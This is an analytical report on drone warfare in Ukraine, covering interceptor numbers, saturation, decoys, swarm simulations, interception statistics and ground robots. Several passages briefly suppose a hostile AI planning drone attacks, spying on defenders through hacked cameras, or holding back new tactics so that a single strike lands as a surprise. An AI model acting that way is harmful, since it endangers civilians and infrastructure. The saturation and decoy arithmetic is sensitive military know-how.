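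The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but fog or a broken radar can make them all miss. That February, SpaceX cut off Starlink satellite terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. The change also disrupted Ukrainian units, and parts of the front lost the ability to intercept drones. Suppose a site has enough interceptors that, on average, only one of 100 attackers gets through, but on one night in ten none of the interceptors can fly. If the attacker picks a night at random, the average rises to about 11. An attacker who used weather forecasts to pick the night would do better. Extra interceptors of the same kind would be grounded too, so adding a different kind of weapon would help more.

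Detection also limits how many attackers the defender can stop. If the sensors miss 10 of the 100, those 10 get through no matter how many interceptors the defender has.

### When a defense is saturated

A defender with thousands of interceptors in storage can still fail if it can't launch them fast enough. Saturation occurs when more attackers arrive than the defense can engage in time. Older theories of combat do not describe this well. According to Davis, Frederick Lanchester's laws, from the First World War, describe two forces that wear each other down by continuous fire. Under these laws, a force twice as large can be four times as powerful.

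Wayne Hughes, an American navy captain, found that missiles need a different model because they arrive together in a salvo. In the simplest version, the defenders can stop a certain number and the rest hit. A weaker fleet that fires first can destroy a stronger one if it fires more missiles than the defenders can stop. Davis argues that attack drones behave like missiles in this respect.

Suppose a site has 20 crews, and each can make four attempts before the drones arrive. The site then has 80 attempts, each with a 60 percent chance of success.

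| Attackers arriving together | Attempts at each | Average number that get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 40 | 2 | 6 | 16% |
| 80 | 1 | 32 | 40% |
| 160 | 1 at half of them, none at the rest | 112 | 70% |

Doubling the attack from 20 to 40 drones lets about 12 times as many through. Beyond 80, the crews have no attempts left, and every extra drone gets through. But if the 160 drones came in eight groups of 20, with enough time between groups for the crews to recover, only about four in total would get through. Software that makes drones arrive together could therefore help an attacker as much as having many more drones.

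Decoys use up attempts in the same way. C4ISRNET reports that foam-and-plywood decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. If 80 armed drones came with 40 decoys and the crews at this site couldn't tell them apart, about 48 armed drones would get through, compared with 32 if they could. Better cameras for telling them apart might therefore help more than another ten crews.

A good crew can stop more drones before it is overwhelmed. One night in March 2026, two Ukrainians shot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement, according to Just Security. This was a record for the Ukrainian armed forces, so planning for every crew to match it would be unwise.

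### Whether enough drones could favor the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that higher spending by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because the attacker goes around it, but doubling its length closes the gap. They call this final stage "defensive saturation". "Full coverage" is a clearer name, because a "saturated" defense usually means one that is overwhelmed, which is nearly the opposite.

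Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missiles can ever provide full coverage. A ship can carry only so many interceptors, and large numbers launched together would get in each other's way and might destroy each other. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and perhaps stop several attackers one after another, so a large enough group might close every gap around a target. They call this result "plausible but far from certain".

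The argument dates from 2019, before any country had used interceptor drones on a large scale, and Ukraine's experience supports only part of it. Ukraine's interceptors usually ram their targets or explode next to them, so, like a missile, each can destroy at most one drone.

Full coverage of a single site looks possible, at least after a warning. Interceptors could form a ring 2 km from a power station, each guarding an area 200 meters wide and 200 meters high, up to a height of 1 km. This would take about 315 interceptors and cost $1.3 million. If the attackers all came from one side, interceptors on the far side could cross the ring in 48 seconds at 300 km/h. A Shahed would cover 2.4 km in that time, so the defenders would need only a little extra warning.

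With batteries that last 20 minutes, keeping the ring in the air all day would take almost 23,000 flights. The interceptors would therefore have to wait on the ground, and the coverage would be only as good as the sensors that triggered their launch. The defender would also need interceptors and sensors at every site it wanted to protect.

Defense must also be stronger than offense at each point, meaning that almost nothing gets through where the defender has as many interceptors as it can use. One interceptor with a 60 percent chance of success is not enough, but sending five at each attacker lets only about one attacker in 100 through. The defender can therefore meet this condition if it has several times as many drones as the attacker.

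Garfinkel and Dafoe measure this in numbers of drones, but the defender also has to pay for its interceptors, so it could stop every attack on a site and still be outspent. Even against Shaheds, sending more interceptors at each drone eventually becomes too expensive. If the defender fires $4,000 interceptors all at once and can let only one Shahed through, it spends more than the attacker once an attack reaches about 3,000 Shaheds. Against $500 drones, it spends more whatever the size of the attack.

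Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that the argument matters less if other weapons stop most of the drones. The formula would not apply to microwave weapons, for example, which don't need a separate interceptor for each drone.

### Simulated battles between swarms

Simulations can test whether defense is stronger when two groups of drones meet. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) modeled armed attackers flying toward a valuable target and armed defenders that came out to meet them. In one example, each side had 40 drones with identical weapons, and the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. The attackers won because they steered around the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at the middle of the attacking group.

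The researchers then varied the numbers and weapons and calculated the attack's effective size. Doubling the number of attackers doubled it, while doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduced it by only about a third, so numbers mattered more than firing speed. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attack became effectively 10 to 100 times larger, so 50 attackers would be as hard to stop as 500 to 5,000.

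The likely reason is that attackers could avoid the defenders before coming within range. This gives buyers a reason to check whether the cheapest interceptor can catch a drone that dodges. But Clark and colleagues stress that the result applies only to the scenario they modeled. They used arbitrary units of distance, so a buyer can't learn from the study how many meters of range are enough. A drone that flies straight to its target also wouldn't get the advantage of avoiding the defenders.

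Better tactics can make a defense much more likely to stop every attacker. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated battles between 8 to 12 attackers and 10 to 16 interceptors. When each interceptor chased the nearest attacker, the defenders stopped 80.2 percent of attackers overall but stopped every attacker in only 14.6 percent of battles. When a central planner also made sure that every attacker had an interceptor assigned to it, the defenders stopped every attacker in 94.6 percent of battles.

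Allen's own method treats the battle as a game in which the attackers also choose their best moves. Against attackers that made sudden turns, it raised the success rate to 96.8 percent, cutting failures by about 41 percent. Dividing up the targets properly was simpler and produced a much larger gain, and any defender with a shared picture of the battle could try it.

The simulation favored the defenders. They always had at least as many drones as the attackers, flew faster and knew where everything was. The simulation also ignored altitude, and the attackers turned at preset times, without reacting to the interceptors. The result is therefore better evidence that planning helps than that a real defense would succeed 96.8 percent of the time. An AI that changed course in response to the interceptors would be harder to stop.

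Imperfect information can let many more attackers through a defense. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) simulated six defenders protecting a site from ten attackers. The defenders intercepted 99.9 percent of the attackers with perfect sensors and 85.6 percent with imperfect ones, so the average number that got through rose from almost none to about one and a half per attack.

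If each of ten attackers had an 85.6 percent chance of being intercepted, independently of the others, the defenders would stop all ten only about 21 percent of the time. In a separate set of 100 runs with somewhat different settings, Pandey and Muniraj found that 23 percent ended without a breach. With a simpler way of assigning defenders to attackers, 7 percent did. Their defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers. They could also go on to another target after each interception, which a ramming drone can't do.

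Ukrainian crews have the same problem with sensors. In a C4ISRNET report on his unit's interceptors, a commander known as Phoenix said, "We just need better radar." A defender who already has several interceptors for each likely attacker may gain more from another radar than from a hundred more interceptors.

A city with few defenders has to decide where to put them before it knows the target. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game on the street maps of 80 cities, usually with four defending drones against four attackers. The defender chooses positions partly at random, so an attacker who knows the general plan can't be sure which neighborhoods are undefended. Each attacker can strike up to four times, and the defenders learn its position only after its first strike.

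With made-up values for the buildings, the planned defense reduced expected losses by a factor of 2.84 compared with the simpler method of chasing the nearest attacker. In six cities where security experts had rated the importance of different places, the average improvement was 34 percent. In one city, the simpler method did better until the researchers made their calculation more precise.

The plan reduces damage but can't prevent it, because in the model an attacker can make its first strike before the defenders know where it is. The model also assumes that the attackers can't see the defending drones. If an AI could watch them through hacked cameras or with the help of people on the ground, placing them at random would protect the city much less. For the largest city, working out the plan took three and a half hours on one computer, so the city would have to do this before an attack.

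## Keeping pace with a changing attacker in Ukraine

Calculating how many interceptors a site needs requires assuming a success rate, but in Ukraine success rates have rarely stayed the same for long, because each side changed its drones when the other found a good defense against them. A new kind of drone is most dangerous before a working defense reaches enough units. That has taken anywhere from a few weeks, when a new radio setting was enough, to about a year.

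### Jamming, cables and nets at the front

In 2022 both armies flew mainly consumer quadcopters, and each tried to jam the other's. RUSI, a London defense institute, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian jamming a major cause. Drone crews switched to radio frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and jammer makers then added those frequencies. Neither side needed a new aircraft, so a full round of change and response could take only weeks or months.

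In February 2024 CNAS (2024), which published Pettyjohn and Campbell's study, gave this cycle as one reason drones had not given either army a decisive edge. Many drone parts are commercial, so each side could quickly copy the other's good ideas. Russia soon had its own improvised attack drones, but Ukraine had more trouble matching Russia's purpose-built military drones and never fully closed that gap.

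Russia made a bigger change in 2024, when it began controlling FPV drones through fiber-optic cables. Ukrainian troops found early examples that spring, and Russia used many more from August, during the fighting in its Kursk region. By early 2025 Ukraine was fielding its own. Jammers can't block signals sent through the cable, and radio receivers can't detect them, but the drone has to carry a heavy spool, can't fly farther than the cable reaches, and is lost if the cable breaks.

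Drones could also get around jamming by steering themselves in the last stretch of the flight. Ukrainian companies were testing this by 2024, and dozens of units were using it by 2026.

Ordinary units had no electronic defense against either change, so they turned to physical ones. Soldiers carried shotguns, and in 2025 both armies hung nets over supply roads. They also hunted each other's drone crews. Nets are simple to make, but the front is more than 1,000 km long, and nets became common about a year after the first fiber-optic drones appeared.

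The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine also neutralized over 43,000 small battlefield drones that month. The ministry didn't say how many Russia had flown, so the success rate is unknown.

### From gun trucks to interceptor drones

Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022. Within months, Ukraine had machine-gun teams hunting them from pickup trucks, and by 2024 it had the network of microphones that guides those teams. Russia responded by flying Shaheds higher and launching more drones. In 2025 Shaheds increasingly flew above the range of machine guns, and on one night that September Russia launched about 810 drones, including decoys.

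Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025 and stood at 80.2 percent in December. It then rose to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*), so the number of drones getting through fell from 198 in every 1,000 to 100. The Defense Ministry credited new air-defense systems and improvements to older ones.

Interceptor drones were probably the most important of these. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). In January 2026 Ukraine destroyed a record 1,704 Shaheds, 70 percent of them with interceptor drones, according to DroneXL, citing *The Economist*. One brigade accounted for a sixth of the total. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, according to *A war of drones*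 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.

Russia launched 2,500 drones in the week of May 11 to 17, and then its attacks declined noticeably. Harasym and colleagues take the decline as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand. They may be right, but Russia was also preparing to use a different drone.

### The jet-powered drones of 2026

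Jet-powered Gerans had already appeared over Ukraine in 2025. In February 2026 DroneXL warned that they flew at 400 to 500 km/h, while Ukraine's interceptors reached only about 350 km/h. Russia launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues. It launched 2,500 more between August 1 and 30, according to a presidential adviser cited in *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026). Some could reach 600 km/h. At that speed, a drone that radar detects 10 km away arrives in one minute.

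The share of drones that Ukraine stopped began falling in June. On September 28, President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was shooting down an average of 57 percent of jet drones and 70 percent of standard drones in large raids, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Both rates were well below March's 90 percent, but large raids are harder to stop than average ones, so the difference doesn't show how much the defense had weakened.

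Meanwhile, Ukraine used fighter aircraft, missiles and gun turrets against the jets, and its companies worked on faster interceptors. The companies had field-tested four models by August 29. *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) reported promising results on September 11 but described mass production as the harder job. By the end of September, a few combat units were using the new interceptors.

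On September 30 Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet drones in 12 hours, or 84 percent. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026) reports a similar result for the next day. The 57 percent rate is a long-term average, and most of the difference probably comes from comparing it with two good days. A handful of new interceptors can't have raised the rate that much in two days.

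But the improvement lasted. In the week of November 22 to 28, Ukraine shot down 77.4 percent of 1,126 jet drones and neutralized 91 percent of the other drones. Vivdych (2026) calculates in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones and to neutralize only about 70 of the others.

These figures imply that Russia launched roughly 780 of the other drones, so the combined rate was about 83 percent. That is lower than in March, even though Ukraine was still stopping about the same share of the slower drones. The main difference was that nearly 60 percent of the drones were now jets.

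Russia's growing production also offset much of Ukraine's progress. If Ukraine had stopped 57 percent of August's 2,500 jets, about 1,075 would have got through. At the late-November pace, about 1,090 a month got through, even though Ukraine was stopping a much larger share. Without that improvement, about 2,070 a month would have got through.

### The Starlink speed limit

Some interceptor crews fly their drones through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, or through its military version, Starshield. A satellite link lets the pilot control an interceptor well beyond the range of a ground radio. On October 14 Ukrainian officials reported that the terminals were losing their connection at speeds above about 160 km/h, which is slower than even a propeller-driven Shahed flies.

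Zelenskyy said the connection failed after about two minutes above the limit, and the drones were lost. To find out whether this was a general fault, Ukraine drove vehicles with Starlink terminals through the European Union at 180 km/h or more. The terminals worked there, according to Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026). Zelenskyy concluded that somebody had deliberately limited the service in Ukraine, while American officials spoke of technical difficulties.

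The restriction had a surprisingly small effect on interception. The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) reports that the share of jet drones Ukraine stopped fell from 77 to about 74 percent between October 14 and 24. The figures come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research institute. Results vary by much more than three points from one raid to the next, so the restriction may not have caused the drop.

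Fighters probably made up for some of the lost interceptors. Zelenskyy said aircraft were shooting down 55 to 60 percent of the jet drones, although ISW considered interceptor drones the most effective weapon. An 11-day comparison can't measure the strain of relying on aircraft. About half of Ukraine's F-16s were in Europe for repairs and maintenance, and one Belgian company was repairing four a month. Aircraft that hunt drones are also unavailable for other missions.

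Zelenskyy confirmed on October 24 that normal speeds had returned. But in December he said a limit over Russian-occupied territory was still keeping interceptors from catching jets (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he had restricted only Starlink.

Russia had a similar problem in February, when SpaceX cut off its unauthorized terminals. Russia has since deployed powerful jammers against Starlink to stop Ukraine's attack drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones* (2026). The Ukrainian maker of the Sting interceptor was reconsidering its plans for air-launched interceptors, and its spokesman mentioned interest in the European satellite company Eutelsat (Vivdych, *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine's Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*,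 2026). A second network would help only if crews had its terminals and had practiced with them before the first network failed.

### What the percentages count

Rates for the same kind of drone, within about two months, differ a great deal:

| Period in 2026 | Share of jets stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average in large raids, as of September 28 | 57% | President Zelenskyy |
| September 30, daytime | 84% | Air Force |
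| Before October 14 | 77% | ISW |
| October 14 to 24 | About 74% | ISW |
| Night before October 26 | 80% | Ukrainian forces |
| As of October 27, Geran-4 only | Nearly 60%, and 80% in some attacks | General Staff |
| November 22 to 28 | 77.4% | General Staff |

The Geran-4 figure comes from *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026). It may be lower because it covers only one model, or because it includes earlier months when Ukraine was intercepting a smaller share. The best estimate seems to be around 75 percent by autumn, but a difference of a few points between two reports means very little.

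The Ukrainian military counts both the drones Russia launches and the drones Ukraine stops. ISW and CSIS calculate their rates from Ukrainian reports, so they can check the arithmetic but not the counts. Ukraine also has reasons to overstate or understate its success, since a high rate reassures its people and a low one helps it ask allies for weapons.

Independent evidence mostly concerns hits. Outsiders can study videos, wreckage and satellite images of damage, but Ukraine restricts pictures of some targets. Even a complete list of hits would not show how many drones Russia launched. These checks can expose a very large exaggeration, such as a claim that nothing got through on a night when several buildings burned, but they can't establish whether the true interception rate was 74 or 77 percent.

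A drone counted as "neutralized" may have been shot down, but it may also have crashed after jamming, or drifted off course and hit something else. Vivdych's figures for November compare jet drones that Ukraine shot down with other drones that it neutralized, so some of the gap between 77 and 91 percent may come from the difference in definition. A jet drone that Ukraine did not shoot down may also have missed its target or crashed on its own.

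Decoys can make a defense look better or worse than it is. Suppose Russia launches 600 armed drones and 300 decoys, and Ukraine reports stopping 91 percent of the 900. If every decoy counts as stopped, Ukraine stopped 86.5 percent of the armed drones and 81 got through. If crews instead recognized and ignored the decoys and stopped 95 percent of the armed drones, 30 armed drones would get through, but the reported rate would be 63 percent.

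The ministry reported that Ukraine stopped 2,688 jet-powered drones and 4,455 other long-range drones in October, but the second number combines armed Shaheds with cheaper Gerberas and pure decoys. The ministry also didn't report how many drones were launched, so the totals don't show how many got through. If Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jet-powered drones, about 800 got through. If it stopped 60 percent, about 1,800 did.

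### Why ballistic missiles are different

Ukraine does far worse against ballistic missiles, which arrive at several times the speed of sound. It intercepted eight ballistic and hypersonic missiles in September, 11 in October and seven in November up to about November 24. An outside group, OSINT Frontline Data Lab, estimated that Russia had launched 331 over 83 days. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) divides the total intercepted by that estimate to get 8 percent. The rate is approximate because the Air Force didn't publish the number of launches, but it would still be only about 16 percent if Russia had launched half as many.

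The main problem was a shortage of Patriot interceptors. Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving 12 a month, and the *Financial Times* reported that the Pentagon was delaying about 60. Russia was launching an estimated 120 missiles a month. Firing two interceptors at each would take 240 a month, nearly five times the rate at which Lockheed Martin made them for all its customers in 2025.

More than 20 Ukrainian companies work on interceptor drones and can change their designs without foreign approval. Patriots come from the United States, which must approve each export. Ukraine's progress against drones is therefore poor evidence that a defender can adapt as quickly to every weapon. An attacker with both cheap drones and ballistic missiles, usually a state, will choose whichever the defender is less able to stop.

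### What set the pace

The dates below are approximate, since both sides usually tried new equipment in small numbers first.

| New threat | Common from | Main answer | Common from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaheds | Autumn 2022 | Gun teams on trucks | Winter 2022–2023 | A few months |
| Fiber-optic FPV drones | August 2024 | Nets and shotguns | 2025 | Up to a year |
| Higher-flying Shaheds in larger raids | First half of 2025 | Interceptor drones | Early 2026 | About a year |
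| Jet-powered drones | July 2026 | Fighters, then faster interceptors | First interceptors in combat in late September | About three months, with mass production still to come |

Feedback from units shortens the delay. The brigade that shot down a sixth of January's Shaheds builds prototypes, tests them and quickly drops the failures, its chief of staff told *The Economist*. Russian crews learn too. After they worked out how one partly autonomous interceptor attacked, they changed how their Shaheds flew, which made the expensive interceptor less useful.

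Production takes longer than learning. Russia spent the year adding buildings to its drone factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, and launched the jets as soon as they left the factory. DroneXL put Russia's output at 404 Shaheds a day early in the year, and its goal at 1,000 a day by the end of 2026. In late November Russia launched only about 270 long-range drones of all kinds a day, so it was either well short of that goal or saving drones for later.

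Both sides depend on Chinese supplies. Harasym and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese state company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fiber, and nearly nine in ten Ukrainian drone makers rely on Chinese components. If China restricted one side's supplies, that could affect the pace of adaptation more than a better design would.

New interceptors also need pilots. At a training range north of Kyiv, the civilians learning to fly the interceptors in early 2026 included a neurologist and a graphic designer. Automatic guidance makes this training easier, but people still have to find the target, launch in time and maintain the equipment.

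Defenders can save time by anticipating an attacker's new weapons. Harasym and colleagues argue that Ukraine's political and military leaders failed to anticipate the jets, which left Russia a step ahead. The dates support this argument. The threat was public by February, and the first new interceptors entered combat about three months after the surge in July. If the work had started in February and taken as long, Ukraine would have had its first models in May, before the jets came in large numbers.

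This criticism relies partly on hindsight. In the spring Ukraine still needed every interceptor it could make against propeller drones, and Russia might have chosen a different improvement. But a few prototypes cost far less than mass production, so Ukraine could have developed a faster interceptor early and waited to see whether it needed thousands.

### Whether the drone always gets through

Ukraine's experience also tests an academic argument from the first year of the war. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) concluded that existing drones do not make attacking easier than defending, at least against a country with modern, connected air defenses. Many analysts had assumed that they do.

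Small size protects drones from radar less than people expect, because a radar's range depends on the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects its signal. Halving the reflection shortens the range by only about 15 percent, and removing 99 percent of it shortens the range by about two thirds. Flying low is more effective because the curve of the earth blocks the radar's signal. A ground radar that detects an aircraft at a height of 10 km from over 400 km away detects one at 200 meters from only 80 km. Radars on hills, masts or aircraft can detect low-flying drones from farther away. Radar software often filters out slow objects, but engineers can change those settings.

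Calcara and colleagues were less certain about the future. Stealthy drones would be harder to detect, but they would also cost more, and radars would improve. Attackers might overwhelm a defense with large numbers of drones, but defenders could use large numbers too.

In a companion article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, in which each improvement on one side leads to a response from the other. Across the two articles they discuss several wars:

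- In Libya in 2019, one side's Chinese-made drones attacked almost freely because the other side had only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Turkey then brought in better missiles and radars, which quickly shot the drones down.
- In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's Turkish-made drones destroyed many of Armenia's air defenses, which were outdated and suffered from jamming. Armenia stopped the drones when it deployed newer systems, but by then it was too late to change the war.
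- In Syria, Russian-made defenses disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020.
- In the first part of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly 20 Turkish-made TB2 drones. A Ukrainian pilot called them "almost useless" once Russia had organized its defenses.

The later record in Ukraine supports their main idea. Shahed drones, higher flights and jet engines each gave Russia a temporary advantage, and Ukraine then recovered at least part of what it had lost. Most of Russia's drones still fail, including most of the fast ones.

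But that conclusion covers only drones heavier than 600 kg, which normally fire weapons and return. It excludes much smaller drones because of their short range and light payloads. A Shahed weighs just 200 kg but can fly more than 1,000 km, and it isn't meant to return. Losing eight or nine TB2s badly weakened a fleet of 20, whereas Russia has kept attacking even when about nine in ten of its Shaheds failed.

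Calcara and colleagues also chose not to measure the balance by cost. They asked whether drones could get through systematically, but Russia doesn't need them to. If 23 percent of a week's jets get through, that still means up to 255 explosions, and crews may not be able to repair a power grid before the next week. The evidence from Ukraine supports the more limited claim that a good defense stops most drones, but that an attacker with enough of them can do serious damage with the rest.

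They might reply that Ukraine never had enough modern air defenses for a fair test, which is partly true. But the shortage of Patriots shows that even an excellent system protects nobody once it runs out of missiles, and few countries have large reserves.

### What AI could speed up

AI could help both sides most with the parts of the cycle that involve information. Russia already changes its drones' routes and heights often, so an attacker would mainly gain speed and the ability to use more data. A defender could use AI to sort sensor recordings, recognize new drone models, tell decoys from armed drones and compare interceptor designs in simulation.

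The US Navy cut the time it takes to study its Red Sea engagements from weeks to two days, which suggests how much time defenders could save. If an attacker has changed only a drone's route or software, a defender might be able to respond within a day by updating its own software.

Factories, flight tests and deliveries limit how fast the rest of the response can go. Suppose, as a made-up example, that answering a new drone takes 16 weeks: eight to understand it and design an interceptor, three for flight tests, and five for production and training. If AI did the analysis and design ten times as fast, the response would still take almost nine weeks. It would take less time if software flew the interceptors and crews needed little training, but someone would still have to make the engines and batteries.

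This favors whoever has factories and spare parts ready. It also favors changing software over changing hardware, and attackers can choose which to change. A drone with a new engine has to go through a factory, where spies or satellites may notice it, but new guidance software can reach thousands of existing drones without visible preparation.

The attacker also chooses when to reveal a change. Russia used jets in small numbers before it used them in the thousands, which gave Ukraine months of warning and a lot of wreckage to study. An AI planning a single attack would have little reason to do the same. It could develop several changes in simulation and use them all on the first night, though some of them might then fail outside the simulation.

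Ukraine could fail to stop a large share of the jet drones for several months and still recover because each one carried a limited amount of explosive and the country kept functioning. A defender that expects only one attack has no later raids to learn from, so it would have to learn beforehand, in exercises where the opposing team may change its drones and tactics without warning.

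## Stopping ground robots and using robots as guards

Defenders don't have to react nearly as fast to ground robots as to drones. A Shahed covers a kilometer in 20 seconds. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots typically travel at no more than 15 km/h, so they need at least four minutes to go as far. They also have to get past ditches, walls and mud on the way.

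Ground machines are harder to defend against in other respects. Some of Ukraine's carry up to 700 kg, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is at least 14 times a Shahed's load. A parked robot can wait for days with its motors off. A driverless truck can join traffic at normal speeds, and a capable humanoid could open a door or pass as one of a factory's own machines. Defenders usually have more time to stop a ground machine than a drone, but they may need that time to work out which machine is hostile.

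### What ground robots have done in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions from January to November 2026, according to defense ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly number rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. It barely grew from October to November, as Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives 31,398 for October. Units earn points for these missions toward new equipment, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, but specialists outside the units verify each mission.

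Combat is a small part of what ground robots do. It accounts for 2 percent of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users of ground robots, according to Bidochko.

Nobody publishes a loss rate for the whole army, and individual units' figures differ widely. One company commander told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an FPV drone. A year later, a commander near Kupiansk said that robots lasted three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, and blamed FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). That implies the chance of losing a robot on each mission rose from about 7 or 8 percent to between 25 and 33 percent.

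Washington Monthly (2026) describes one failure. A crew of five spent about five hours driving three explosive robots toward a Russian bunker. They were running late, so the robots neared the target in daylight. Russian troops spotted them, and a single drone destroyed two. The explosion destroyed the third. By the unit's own count, 75 percent of its robots complete their missions.

Many robots fail without being attacked. Wet black soil clogs their running gear, according to a commander quoted by Euromaidan Press. A broken video link can strand a robot in a crater, and Starlink often can't carry the continuous video that combat robots need. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* reports that when a battery dies or a robot gets stuck, soldiers may have to walk several kilometers to recover it.

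Aerial drones are probably the best weapon against ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts more than 500 Russian robots destroyed or disabled in August. The totals are less certain, because *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff separately counted only 3,213 since 2022. The counts may differ because some robots were hit twice or repaired, but this is a guess.

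### Attacks without infantry

Ukraine's Khartiia brigade carried out the country's first attack with only robots and drones in late 2024, according to Bidochko. The best-documented case came in the summer of 2025. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, video shows a ground robot blowing itself up at a Russian position, then a cardboard sign asking to surrender appearing above the trench and two soldiers coming out. The 3rd Assault Brigade said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2026) that it had used no infantry. Washington Monthly, however, describes "almost no infantry support" and reports that a Ukrainian soldier approached the Russians once they were lying down. The surrender is well established, but the claim that no infantry took part is less certain.

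The evidence for later attacks is thinner:

- In April 2026 the president's office said that drones and ground robots had captured a position without infantry or losses. 404 Media found it unclear which mission this was.
- Khartiia released footage of a robot-only attack near Kupiansk, according to UNITED24 Media. The footage shows strikes on the position, but the unit chose what to publish.
- Russia claims a similar attack in Zaporizhzhia. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, calls it "purported" because the account comes from Moscow.

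In the largest attack, which became public in November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines near Lyman. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал traces the report to Russian military channels and an Israeli commentator who studied them. Russian sources said their drones had stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won. This account is more believable because he was writing for a Ukrainian outlet, which had no obvious reason to invent a defeat.

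People steered the robots in these attacks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots will mostly support soldiers for the foreseeable future, because they handle obstacles badly and most need a constant control link. Bidochko reports that each additional machine still generally needs another operator. Software could remove that need, as with drones, but the robots would still have to deal with mud and attacks from above.

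### Barriers, entrances and identity checks

A common American standard tests vehicle barriers by crashing a 6.8-tonne truck into them at up to 80 km/h. A one-tonne robot moving at 15 km/h has less than 1 percent of the truck's energy at that top speed, so a barrier that stops the truck will easily stop the robot. However, posts that stop cars leave gaps for pedestrians, and small robots can fit through them. Where small robots are expected, a site also needs a continuous wall, fence or ditch. The barrier should stand well away from anything valuable in case a robot explodes at the barrier.

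Ground barriers can't stop a robot that arrives by air. *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that large drones have dropped ground robots behind Russian lines. Defenders therefore have to plan air and ground defense together.

A staged entrance has two gates and never opens both at once. A delivery truck drives through the first gate, which closes behind it, and guards inspect the truck before they open the second. This gives them time to find a hidden machine or an unexpected load. The inspections slow deliveries, however. If each one takes five minutes, one entrance can handle 12 trucks an hour, and staff at a busy warehouse will be tempted to skip some inspections.

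Guards can check a robot's identity electronically. The robot proves it holds a secret key, and the site's computer checks whether that robot is due to arrive. This stops a stranger's robot that looks like the usual one, but not a hijacked robot, which still has its key, or a robot that hasn't been hijacked but carries a bomb someone loaded earlier. The site would also have to weigh and inspect the cargo.

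A fleet's owner can use a stop command to halt a hijacked delivery robot, provided that the hijacker hasn't disabled the command. Defenders can't use one to halt a machine that belongs to the attacker.

If a machine gets past all this, someone has to disable it. Armies use mines, heavy machine guns, anti-tank weapons and drones. A civilian site can't lay mines where its staff walk, and police pistols don't work well against a truck. Tire spikes and barriers that rise from the road are more practical, but they have to be in the right place beforehand.

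### Defenses that assume a human body

Many ordinary security measures work because people feel pain or fear prison. The table covers a humanoid robot that can walk, climb and use tools about as well as a healthy adult, which today's models can't do.

| Defense | Would it still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thick walls and strong locked doors | Yes, for a time | They delay a robot about as long as a person with the same tools |
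| Posts and other vehicle barriers | No | A humanoid can go wherever a pedestrian can |
| Staged entrance | Yes | The doors hold the robot while guards check it |
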